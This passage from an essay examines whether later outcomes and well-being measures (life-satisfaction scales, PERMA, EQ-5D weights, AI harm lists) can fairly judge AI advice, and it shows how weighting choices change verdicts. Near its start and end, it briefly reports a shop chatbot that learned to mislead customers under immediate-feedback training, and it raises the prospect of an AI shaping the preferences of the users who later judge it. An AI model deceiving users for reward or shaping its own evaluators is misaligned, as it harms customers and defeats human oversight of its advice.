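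Baron and Hershey supply the best reply. They gave people all the information the decision-maker had, so the outcome could add nothing relevant. Outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knows more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker also has a motive to deceive. Both conditions can hold for an AI. The shop's chatbot had access to the product table, which the customer could not see, and training on immediate feedback rewarded it for misleading the customer.

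Training also uses many cases, so luck matters less. If an AI recommends the operation to 1,000 similar patients, about 80 will die and 920 will survive. Rewarding each result by its value gives an average close to

$$0.92\,V(\text{success}) + 0.08\,V(\text{death})$$

which is the score that a well-informed judge would have given the advice in advance. It does no harm that people confuse a good result with a wise decision, as long as they value the results correctly. The method is much less reliable for rare disasters. Advice that kills one person in 100,000 would have a perfect record in 99% of samples of 1,000.

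Averaging does not help if the result changes the judges' values. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate the desirability of living ten more years in pain without an operation, on a scale from 0 for death in surgery to 100 for a successful operation. When a doctor had made the decision, students rated the years of pain higher if the operation had failed than if it had succeeded. This shift did not appear when the patient had decided, so the evidence is mixed. When it did appear, it cannot have come from better knowledge, because nobody learns what it is like to live with pain from a death in surgery. If the worker's view of family visits changes after two years away, it will be harder to tell whether the worker has learned what the visits are worth or is only reacting to how the move turned out.

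## Whether a life-satisfaction score can settle trade-offs

A company that commits in advance to judging by life satisfaction can compare the scores without asking whether two years away have changed the worker's values. But most choices trade one good for another, as when the worker gave up family visits for pay. The scores must therefore show not only that both are good for people but also the trade-off rate, which is how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Supporters of life satisfaction expect to find that rate in survey data, whereas critics expect that somebody will have to choose it.

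### Two groups with the same average

Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI adviser. After a year, everyone in group A rates their life satisfaction at 5, while half of group B rate theirs at 2 and half at 8. Both groups average 5, but only if the analyst leaves the answers unadjusted.

| How the analyst codes the answers | Group A | Group B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5 | (2 + 8)/2 = 5 | Neither |
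| Squared | 25 | (4 + 64)/2 = 34 | B |
| Square roots | 2.24 | (1.41 + 2.83)/2 = 2.12 | A |

All three codings keep the answers in the same order, with 8 above 5 and 5 above 2. Squaring is right if each step up the scale stands for a bigger change in satisfaction than the step below it, and taking square roots is right if each step stands for a smaller one. We can't tell from the answers alone which is true. If the answers give only an order, then averaging them is a mistake and, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out, it makes no sense to call Finland the happiest country because its average is 7.889.

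An analyst might also take square roots for a different reason, to give extra weight to people with low scores. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) warn in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* against confusing that value judgment with a claim about how much satisfaction each step on the scale represents. The calculation is the same either way, so an analyst could make the value judgment while believing they were only correcting the scale.

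### Bond and Lang's result

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness. They consider surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Each answer covers a range, so two people who both say "pretty happy" may differ widely in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, a researcher can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only under conditions that real groups almost never meet: nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A who are very happy is at least as large as the share of B who are pretty happy.

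Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. That settles the ranking only if both curves are equally wide. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale will eventually reverse it. If a group has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ before the upper end is stretched, its mean afterwards is

$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the stretch. Two groups change places when $c$ passes

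$$c = \frac{2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}.$$

Suppose group 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group 2 has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. Then $c = 0.4/0.4 = 1$, and stretching the upper end of the scale any more than this puts group 2 ahead. If the happier group also has the larger variance, stretching the lower end enough reverses the ranking.

Bond and Lang (2018) applied this method to nine well-known findings, including those on income, age, marriage and disability. It could reverse all nine, though some required stretching the scale much more than others. One of the nine was a trade-off rate between inflation and unemployment. Bond and Lang concluded that such findings depend heavily on the researcher's beliefs about how happiness is distributed, or on the rule the researcher chooses for combining different people's happiness.

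### How much stretching is plausible

Kaiser and Vendrik reply that a reversal may be possible but not plausible. They show that recoding the answers can reverse a comparison only if a change moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another. The comparison between groups A and B can be reversed because everyone in A is happier than half of B and less happy than the other half. If B's users had answered 5 and 6, no coding that kept the answers in order could have put A ahead.

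Average happiness in the United States did not rise between 1973 and 2006, although the country grew much richer. As income per head rose, fewer people called themselves very happy, but fewer also called themselves not too happy. Average happiness would have risen with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik accept that people may use a three-answer scale this way, but no spacing of the answers makes the rise statistically significant.

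With eleven answers, reversals usually require a much more extreme recoding. Kaiser and Vendrik describe one that makes the step from 9 to 10 over 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1, and most of the relevant reversals in their German data need an even more extreme one. Bond and Lang can still produce a reversal where recoding cannot, by supposing that some people at the extremes react in the opposite way to everyone else without changing their answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider this highly speculative, since nobody has observed such reactions.

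This is a good defence of surveys that ask whether something makes people more or less satisfied, but it does not extend to trade-off rates, as Kaiser and Vendrik themselves point out. Suppose a survey has three answers: low, medium and high. Among 100 people, losing a job moves 12 from medium to low and 8 from high to medium. A certain pay rise moves 3 from low to medium and 5 from medium to high.

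| Size of the lower and upper steps | Harm from job loss | Benefit of pay rise | Pay rises that make up for a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 24 + 8 = 32 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 2.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 2.2 |

Job loss is bad and the pay rise is good under any spacing of the scale. The rate between them changes with the spacing because job loss mostly reduces scores low on the scale, while the pay rise mostly increases scores higher up. With more extreme spacings, the rate could be anywhere between 8/5 = 1.6 and 12/3 = 4.

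### Asking people how long the steps are

How far real trade-off rates move depends on how unevenly people space the points on the scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then moved sliders, one for each number, along a line until the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Participants had to spend at least a minute on the task, and the main analysis excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test about it.

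The researchers summarised each person's spacing in one number:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the steps}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}$$

$C$ is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. It would be 0.17 if five steps were one and a half times the average length and five were half the average length.

The average was also 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a $C$ above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results, and the unevenness was about 0.14 in a test with height like the one Plant reviewed.

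Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly uneven. It is mild compared with a scale on which one step is 8,000 times as long as another, but by the same formula, squaring a scale from 0 to 10 gives a $C$ of only 0.19. So an amount of unevenness that people actually report is about enough to put group B ahead of group A. The effect may be smaller in a large survey, where differences between people could partly cancel out. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.20 as a rough upper limit for the average.

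### Signs survive and rates do not

They then tested published research against that limit. They reproduced over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers, including 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. For each estimate, a program searched for the least uneven spacing that would overturn it.

| Well-being research | Spacing about as uneven as people report | Any spacing that keeps the order |
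|---|---|---|
| Estimates that can change sign | 25% | About 60% |
| Significant main results that can lose significance | 15% | 24% |
| Average rate between unemployment and income | 2 to 5 | 1 to 10 |

The 25% is less worrying than it looks because most of those estimates are for background variables, and the papers never printed them. Among the statistically significant results that the papers discussed, hardly any changed sign under a plausible spacing. Surveys about trust, political preferences and attitudes to risk were at least as vulnerable as surveys about well-being, so economists who reject life satisfaction for this reason would have to reject those surveys too.

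Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025 draft) covered about 30,000 estimates and warned that statistical inference becomes unreliable even when the steps between points on the scale are only modestly uneven. The 2026 version finds that significance is largely robust. Nearly all results with a p-value below 0.001 remain significant however the steps are spaced, but about 85% of those between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under a plausible spacing. Both versions find that the relative sizes of effects are unreliable.

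The trade-off rate between unemployment and income, drawn from nine studies that measured both, can vary tenfold, from 1 to 10, if the points on the satisfaction scale can have any spacing that preserves their order. Plausible spacings narrow it to between 2 and 5. The studies use the logarithm of household income, since an extra $1,000 matters less to richer people, so a rate of $r$ means that income would have to be multiplied by $e^r$ to make up for being unemployed. That is about 7 times the original income at a rate of 2 and about 148 times at a rate of 5.

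Nobody would seriously value a job at 148 times their income. The estimates probably have other faults, and Kaiser and Lepinteur note that they give a true trade-off rate only if they measure causes rather than correlations. A single large survey of 1.2 million Americans gives better estimates, with a rate of 1.65 for equal steps and between 1.49 and 1.91 for plausible ones. For a household on $54,000 a year, equal steps imply that unemployment lowers satisfaction as much as an extra $226,000 a year raises it. The plausible range is about $187,000 to $312,000.

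Differences of this size can change a decision. Suppose a policy would double the household incomes of 100 people and put 25 others out of work without changing their household incomes. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, the benefit is 69 units. The harm is 25 times the trade-off rate, which is 50 units at a rate of 2 and 125 at a rate of 5. With the same survey answers, the benefit therefore exceeds the harm at a rate of 2 but not at a rate of 5.

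The spacing of the answers is a factual matter, so this does not yet prove that trade-offs need a value judgment. More experiments like the one with sliders could narrow the range. Until they do, a company could follow Kaiser and Lepinteur's advice to work out the whole range, and use the scores to decide only when every plausible spacing gives the same result. That would be an honest use of the measure, but somebody would still have to decide cases like this one.

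Bond and Lang would rather not depend on a single score. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look at indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Bond called a single summary score "really seductive". Counting deaths avoids the problem of uneven steps on the scale, but a government that counts both deaths and pollution still needs an exchange rate between them.

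### When a 7 stops meaning the same thing

Everything so far assumes that people keep using the scale in the same way, which is one of Plant's conditions for comparing scores. Kaiser and Vendrik set this question aside, and Kaiser and Lepinteur tested only the spacing between the scale's points. Their reassuring results about signs therefore hold only if the meaning of the numbers stays the same.

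Scale shift happens when the same person's 7 comes to mean a different level of satisfaction. Suppose the worker's satisfaction could be measured in fixed units. Before the move it is 70, and a 10 stands for the best life the worker can imagine, at 100. After two years in a richer city their satisfaction is 84, but they have also seen better lives than they had imagined, and a 10 now stands for 120. Since 84/120 equals 70/100, they answer 7 again.

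A worker whose scale has shifted is more satisfied but still answers 7, whereas a worker who has got used to a higher salary is no more satisfied than before, so the unchanged 7 is correct. Mark Fabian draws this distinction in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (2022). He argues that people who would say their lives are improving may give the same number year after year, which would make the numbers misleading in cost-benefit analysis.

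Researchers can look for scale shift by asking people to rate their past lives again. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* also takes this approach. If the worker answered 7 two years ago but now rates that same time in their life a 5, either the worker now uses the scale differently or the worker's memory is wrong. Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make bad memory an unconvincing explanation, and still found evidence of shift.

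The effect of scale shift may be large. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used old American surveys in which people rated both their present and their past lives. After correcting for scale shift, they found that American well-being had risen substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with income. On this account, Americans seemed to grow richer but no happier largely because their use of the scale changed. Prati and Senik use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction during the war as they did before it.

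If that is right, an unchanged average can hide a large gain or a disaster. But the correction relies on people's memories, and people may like to think that they have made progress. It also brings back the value judgment that the score was supposed to make unnecessary. A researcher who asks the worker to rate the old life again is asking the worker to judge its value again, this time knowing the results. If the old rating was 7 and the new one is 5, the researcher has to decide which to believe.

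### A longer examination that patients preferred

The same conflict between experience and memory appears in a medical experiment that Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003). A colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, was often painful at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three more minutes at the end. Those extra minutes were uncomfortable, but less so than the earlier part of the examination.

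Patients who had the longer examination went through everything the others did, plus some further discomfort, yet they remembered it as less unpleasant. They rated it 4.4 on average on a ten-point scale, against 4.9 for the ordinary examination. Earlier work by Kahneman and Redelmeier had suggested that people's memories of pain depend heavily on its worst and last moments and hardly at all on how long it lasted, which would explain the difference. Over the next few years, patients in the longer group were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

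People can judge those extra minutes differently without being mistaken about the facts, because they use different outcome standards. Someone who adds up affect, meaning how people feel from moment to moment, records more discomfort. Someone who asks patients afterwards records an improvement, as does someone who relies on revealed satisfaction, because more patients returned.

More data could settle the part of the disagreement that is about consequences. Colonoscopies can catch cancer early, so if a gentler ending makes patients more likely to return, even a strict hedonist could approve of it because it could prevent worse suffering later. That reasoning does not apply to an 85-year-old who will never need another examination. The doctor has to choose between sparing this patient three minutes of discomfort and leaving them with a slightly better memory, and the trial cannot show which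 matters more.

Whether patients return for another examination cannot break the tie either, because they make that decision from memory. Anyone who thinks memory is a poor guide to what happened will think the decision is a poor guide too. Researchers could explain the whole experiment to patients and ask which ending they want. That would be a reasonable way to treat them, but it would replace the measures with a new judgment.

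### Choosing the option with less happiness

People also knowingly pass up happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and two colleagues gave about 2,700 Americans imaginary choices, including one between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours allowed only six. People said which job they thought would make them happier, or more satisfied with life, and which they would choose.

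The two answers matched about 83% of the time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use well-being scores to make decisions. But the mismatches followed a pattern. When choosing between the two jobs, people tended to pick the higher salary even when they expected to be happier with more sleep. Across the study, their choices also reflected the purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status they expected to gain.

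A supporter of life satisfaction can say that these people are choosing badly, perhaps because money impresses them too much. On a desire theory, they may be choosing well, because they want things other than their own happiness. Concern for the family's happiness fits the desire theory better, and the pull of a large salary could fit either. Since the choices were imaginary, some people may also have given the answer they thought sounded sensible.

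Later work makes it harder to treat the life-satisfaction score as the obvious best measure. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) found that people interpret well-being questions differently from how researchers assume, and that interpretations also vary between questions and between social groups. Small changes in wording brought people's interpretations closer to the intended ones. But before clarifying a question, a researcher must decide what it should cover, such as whether a mother rating her life should count how her children are doing.

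In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) support creative uses of happiness data in economics but think policy will probably need more data and a better understanding of them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, Benjamin has also worked with government agencies in New Zealand and Israel to test measures that give more prominence to things people care about, such as health, social connections and the environment.

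Supporters of a single score can still settle all these conflicts in advance by ignoring the moment-by-moment pain, the return visits and the stated choices. But whoever makes that rule has already judged that the patient's memory matters more than the extra minutes, and that the tired employee earning $140,000 would have been better off with the sleep.

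## Who sets the weights for flourishing and social harm

A company could measure health, sleep, friendships and purpose separately instead of relying on one score. It would then know more about a well-paid, tired employee, but it would still have to decide whether the salary makes up for the lost sleep. Any company that wants its AI to promote flourishing or prevent social harm faces the same problem, because both terms evaluate as well as describe, both cover many things, and what harms some people often benefits others.

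To reach one verdict, the company needs a list of items, a weight for each item and a rule for adding up different people. If $\Delta x_{ij}$ is the change in item $j$ for person $i$, a simple index is

$$W = \sum_i p_i \sum_j w_j \, \Delta x_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of the item and $p_i$ is the weight of the person, which is 1 for everybody if all people count equally. Observation can supply the changes. Surveys can also find out what weights people would choose, so the weights may look like facts too. But somebody has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and whether to use their answers.

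### Drawing up the list

The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 2011 that flourishing has five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Their initials spell PERMA. In 2016 Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published a questionnaire based on his list, the PERMA Profiler. People answer its 23 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Three questions cover each element, and the rest ask about overall happiness, negative feelings, health and loneliness. The overall score is the average of the answers to the fifteen element questions and the happiness question.

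Suppose the worker who moved for a better-paid job now answers 3 points higher on each question about accomplishment and 3 points lower on each question about relationships. The overall score stays the same because the questionnaire has three questions about each, so a point of accomplishment counts as much as a point of relationships. If it had six questions about relationships, the same move would lower the score.

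Abdallah and Mahoney (2024), in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, drew up a longer list for the OECD. Eudaimonia is a Greek word for living well, as opposed to feeling good. They assessed 14 candidate elements and recommended measuring 12.

| Recommendation | Elements |
|---|---|
| Core | Meaning and purpose; autonomy; relatedness (closeness to others); competence and accomplishment |
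| Standard | Vitality; personal growth; self-esteem; interest; hope |
| Experimental | Beneficence (the sense of doing good); pursuit of challenge; balance and harmony |
| Leave out | Pro-social behaviour; flow (complete absorption in an activity) |

Each element of flourishing was judged on seven criteria. An element did well if most of nine leading theories included it, if people could report it as a feeling, and if its predictors differed from those of life satisfaction. It also did well if it predicted good personal outcomes, such as health, or helpful behaviour towards others. These last two criteria depend on an earlier judgment that health and helpfulness are good.

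The last two criteria favoured elements that national statistical offices already measured or that the OECD had recommended in 2013. Statisticians have good reason to want figures they can compare over time, but this does not show that an element matters. Abdallah and Mahoney approached 12 countries, for example, none of which measured balance or harmony. They also note that questions about control over one's own life may suit Western countries better than more collectivist societies.

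The choice of elements can change who seems to be flourishing. In European survey data from 2012, Abdallah and Mahoney found that women tended to report more meaning and purpose than otherwise similar men, but less autonomy. An index could put either sex ahead, depending on how it weighted these elements. Abdallah and Mahoney recommend measuring several elements because each gives a different picture. The OECD (2025) has only one question about eudaimonia among its three core questions, on how worthwhile people find what they do.

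A government can publish twelve separate figures and let readers weigh them, but a company that trains an AI on outcomes needs a single overall judgment of those outcomes.

### Asking people to choose between lives

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed a way to find the weights in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). Since people sometimes knowingly choose a life with less happiness, the economists wanted weights that reflect everything people care about. Their method has four steps:

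1. Researchers collect aspects of life that philosophers, psychologists and economists have considered important. The list in the paper has 136, including health, family happiness, freedom and being a good person.
2. A survey describes two options that differ in a few aspects, such as slightly better health in one and somewhat more freedom in the other, and people say which they would choose.
3. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much a small improvement in each aspect counts.
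4. Another survey tracks how much of each aspect people have, and the index multiplies the changes by the weights.

Several thousand Americans made choices that showed how much weight they gave to different aspects of well-being. They gave large weights to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to aspects of family, security, freedom and values that surveys rarely measure.

If people were equally willing to take one more point of relationships or two more points of accomplishment, relationships would get twice the weight. The worker's result would then be

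$$1 \times 3 - 2 \times 3 = -3$$

and the move would count as a loss. This is a more direct way to find a trade-off rate than inferring it from satisfaction scores, because it asks people about the trade-off itself.

Still, the choices are hypothetical, and one point on the accomplishment scale has to mean the same thing in the choice as in the later survey. Items on a long list also overlap. Someone whose family is happier will probably be happier too, so an index could count one improvement twice.

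Averaging hides disagreement as well. If half the population would give up two points of accomplishment for one of relationships, and the other half would give up two points of relationships for one of accomplishment, the average weights are equal even though nobody weights the two equally. The company could give each person their own weights, but it would then need some other way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

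### Scoring health in two stages

Health economists have made the split between facts and values unusually clear. They use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme ones. The answers combine into 3,125 possible health states, and patients report only which one they are in.

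The value of each state comes from other people. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), by Donna Rowen and colleagues, reports interviews with 1,200 adults across the country. Interviewers asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. On the scale used, full health is 1 and being dead is 0, so someone who finds ten years in a certain state as good as eight years in full health values that state at 0.8. Each person valued ten states, and a statistical model used the answers to estimate values for all 3,125 states. The worst state scores −0.567, so the public considers it worse than being dead.

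An analyst starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, list values for two common states, from which the amounts follow. Slight anxiety or depression costs 0.041, and slight pain costs 0.056. A patient with slight anxiety and no other problem therefore scores

$$1 - 0.041 = 0.959$$

and one who also has slight pain scores

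$$1 - 0.041 - 0.056 = 0.903.$$

Multiplying the score by time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in the second state count as 9.03 QALYs, and a treatment that removed the pain for those ten years would add 0.56.

Cheng and Li also give the scores under an earlier set of weights for England. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) derived those weights from interviews with 996 people. The scores are 0.922 and 0.859, so slight anxiety lowers the score by 0.078 and slight pain lowers it by 0.063. If a clinic can relieve either slight pain in 1,000 people or slight anxiety in another 1,000, for a year, the same patient answers lead to different choices under the two sets of weights. Treating the pain gains more QALYs under the UK weights (56 against 41), but treating the anxiety gains more under the England weights (78 against 63).

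Part of that difference may come from method. An independent review raised concerns about the data and modelling behind the England weights, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, did not adopt them. But nobody has a true value for slight anxiety to check either set against.

The choice of weights often matters little. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 people with two sets of weights and got averages of 0.891 and 0.885. The gap was larger for people in very bad health, who averaged 0.243 with the UK weights and 0.313 with the England ones. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* compared different countries' weights in two international trials, and the highest and lowest estimates of the gain in quality of life differed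 by only about 0.01.

### Patients or the public

NICE requires weights that come from a representative sample of the public. One argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may need it. Most people also don't know which illness they will get, so they have little reason to favour one group of patients. The main argument for asking patients instead is that they know what the illness is like. Healthy people who imagine a disability tend to think about losing an ability and may overlook how people adjust over the following years. Patients often rate life with their condition more highly than the public does.

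That difference has an awkward consequence. Suppose the public values a health state at 0.3 and the patients in it value it at 0.6. One treatment gives a patient two more years of life in that state, and another restores a patient to full health for two years.

| Whose values | Two more years in the state | Two years of full health instead |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 QALYs | 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 QALYs |
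| The patients' | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs | 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 QALYs |

Patients' reports of coping well therefore strengthen the case for keeping them alive but weaken the case for curing them, so neither set of values favours patients in general.

More evidence could settle part of this dispute. If the public expects people with a certain condition to be miserable, and most are not, the public has made a factual mistake, which researchers could address by telling people how patients live before asking for a valuation. But some patients may be content because they have stopped hoping for things they can no longer do. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit what a person can get. Patients and the public could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether such contentment makes up for the loss, because that is a question about value.

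Swedish researchers have also derived weights from people's ratings of their own current health. *Construct validity and responsiveness of EQ-5D-3L and EQ VAS in psoriatic arthritis* used the UK public's weights for its main results and the Swedish experience-based ones as a check.

### How blindness became less bad

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to illness and injury around the world. It uses weights from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The weight for blindness was about 0.6 in the first edition, which covered 1990, then 0.195 in the 2010 edition and 0.187 in the 2013 edition.

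The weight for blindness changed because the researchers had asked different people a different question. For the first edition, panels of health professionals weighed benefits to people with one condition against benefits to people with another. For the 2010 edition, about 30,000 members of the public read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. Many people would call a blind person otherwise healthy, so this question tends to produce a low weight. The researchers defended the change by saying that they wanted to measure only loss of health, not everything a person loses by being blind.

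For 1,000 people who are blind for a year, the estimated loss fell from 600 years of healthy life to 195. A health ministry that could either prevent those cases or save 300 years of life by preventing early deaths would have reason to prevent the blindness under the old weight and the deaths under the new one. The study recalculates earlier years whenever it changes its methods, so its trends stay consistent. But someone who compared the old report with the new one might conclude that the world had become much better at dealing with blindness.

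### Adding up different people

People who agree on the weight of every condition may still disagree about how to combine benefits to different patients. Adding QALYs, like adding points of life satisfaction, counts each one equally, whoever gains it. It also gives less credit for an extra year of life for someone whose health scores 0.6 than for someone in full health, which many disabled people regard as discrimination.

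NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that committees multiply the gains from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition deprives people of a large amount, or a large share, of the healthy life they could otherwise expect. Suppose one treatment gives a QALY to each of 100 patients with a very severe condition, and another gives a QALY to each of 150 patients with a milder one. Simple addition favours the second treatment by 150 QALYs to 100, but applying the higher multiplier to the first puts it ahead by 170 to 150.

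Adding across people also requires a common unit. The interviews set full health at 1 and death at 0 for everybody, so a year of full health counts the same for someone who loves life as for someone who is tired of it. This may be the fairest rule, but it doesn't come from measuring how much each person enjoys life. Cheng, Li and Thakumar mention recent critics who doubt that such interviews can support comparisons between people at all.

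The same people may also answer differently when they think about others. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, points out that the interviews ask people about their own health. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many prefer improving those patients' quality of life to extending their lives. The new UK weights tend to favour extending life. These answers do not contradict each other, because people may want something different for themselves from what they think a health service owes to everyone.

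### From health to the harms of AI

A developer that wants to track social harm has no equivalent of the EQ-5D. Denton and colleagues provide a starting list, which contrasts the early benefits of AI with effects that may build up with long use.

| Part of well-being | Early benefits | Possible later harms |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less mental effort, faster work | Weaker critical thinking and skills, more uniform ideas |
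| Social life | Company, advice, practice for hard conversations | Weaker social skills, withdrawal, less patience with people |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore without being judged, more confidence | Less trust in one's own judgment, less sense of owning one's work |

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on while gradually losing expertise. The idea that chatbots will change how communities remember shared events is so far only a warning from researchers.

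Some possible harms would not appear in an average of users' scores. If people get answers from AI and stop contributing to shared sources of knowledge, even those who have never used the product lose something. To count this loss, a developer would have to add an item for society as a whole or survey non-users as well.

Denton and colleagues do not propose weights, and they reject replacing users' immediate preferences with one fixed view of their long-term good. They point out that standards of well-being vary between cultures and that overriding what users want raises the problem of paternalism. They ask for openness about four things, each of which corresponds to a part of the index. Whose welfare counts determines the people in the sum, the values determine the items and their weights, the distribution of benefits and harms affects how much each person counts, and the time horizon determines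 when the company measures the changes.

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A company follows 1,000 users of an AI companion for a year, alongside a comparison group. At the start, 200 of the users were isolated and 800 had friends they saw regularly. The company measures feelings and social health on scales from 0 to 10 and finds these average changes:

| Users | Feelings | Social health |
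|---|---|---|
| 200 isolated people | +1.5 | 0 |
| 800 others | +0.1 | −0.4 |

One analyst gives both items equal weight, because the company has no good reason to rank one above the other. Another counts social health double, because friends and relatives also suffer when someone withdraws, and the survey did not include them.

| Weighting | Isolated people | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items count equally | 200 × 1.5 = 300 | 800 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −240 | +60 |
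| Social health counts double | 200 × 1.5 = 300 | 800 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −560 | −260 |

The first analyst concludes that the product does good overall, and the second concludes that it does harm, although both accept the same data and are trying to be fair. If the second analyst also counts isolated people double because they were worst off, those people's gain becomes 600 and the total becomes +40, which changes the second analyst's verdict to good overall.

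The company could survey the friends and relatives rather than guess about them. It would still need to decide how much their loss counts against the isolated users' relief. The same problem can arise with real products. For example, people who left Facebook felt slightly better but knew less about the news.

### Setting the weights once

Defenders of outcome standards can accept all this and reply that a fair procedure should set the weights once, and analysts can then apply them without judging each case. The new UK health weights are a good example. NICE says the study behind them had a steering group of academics and public bodies, an independent team that checked the data and modelling, and patients and members of the public who helped shape it. NICE then consulted on how to use the weights and adopted them on 27 August 2026. An analyst can now score any adult patient's answers without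 judging how bad pain is.

An AI company could similarly publish its list of harms, interview a representative sample of the people its product affects, and fix the weights before testing the product. Others would then notice if anyone changed a weight to rescue a favoured product.

The health weights also show a drawback of this approach. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions using the new weights in place of those from the 1990s. On average, the cost of gaining one QALY fell by 11.1% for cancer drugs and rose by 61.4% for drugs that treat other conditions without extending life. Most poor health states score higher under the new weights, so extra years of life count for more and improvements in health count for less, as in the example of patients' and the public's values.

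The drugs that now look worse value for money include treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some medicines, though he speaks for the drug industry, which has an interest in the matter. NICE acknowledges that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and plans to reduce the harm by promoting the flexibility its methods already allow. If its committees use that flexibility because the weights gave a troubling result, they are making a new value judgment.

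This does not refute the defenders, who need only claim that most cases don't require a new judgment. NICE will not review its old recommendations just because the weights have changed. But weights go out of date. NICE replaced the old ones partly because the population, medicine and public attitudes had changed in thirty years. OHE points out that the new weights give relatively more importance to anxiety, depression and usual activities than the old ones did, and relatively less to mobility and self-care. Weights may also not suit a new group of people. The new ones are for adults, and researchers are preparing a separate set for children.

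A new kind of outcome is harder to deal with than a new drug. If a chatbot makes people anxious, the EQ-5D already has a question about anxiety and a weight for the answer. It has no question about sight, so it can record blindness only through its effects on things like usual activities. Its weight for slight anxiety also doesn't determine the weight of an effect that none of its questions describe.

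According to research that Denton and colleagues cite, people who talk to a chatbot for a long time can come to see their own personality as more like the chatbot's, without realising it. Neither the EQ-5D nor the PERMA Profiler has a question about this, and people may disagree about whether it is a harm at all, especially if the chatbot is kind and patient. Researchers could interview another 1,200 people to find a weight for it, but they would first have to describe it. "You slowly become more like your chatbot" would probably get a worse rating than "you slowly become more patient", even if both described the same change in the same person.

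## Whether the later judge is independent of the AI being judged

Researchers could ask people who have become more like a chatbot whether the change is harmful, but those people would answer with a personality the chatbot had helped to form. Someone who has become more patient, or more passive, may now like being that way.

Liang and colleagues used simulated shops to train a chatbot with hindsight. The chatbot could mislead customers about a television but could not change what they wanted from one. An AI that people talk to for months or years may change what they want. Their later approval would then be a poor check on its advice, because the advice would have helped produce the approval.

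### Learning to like what one has

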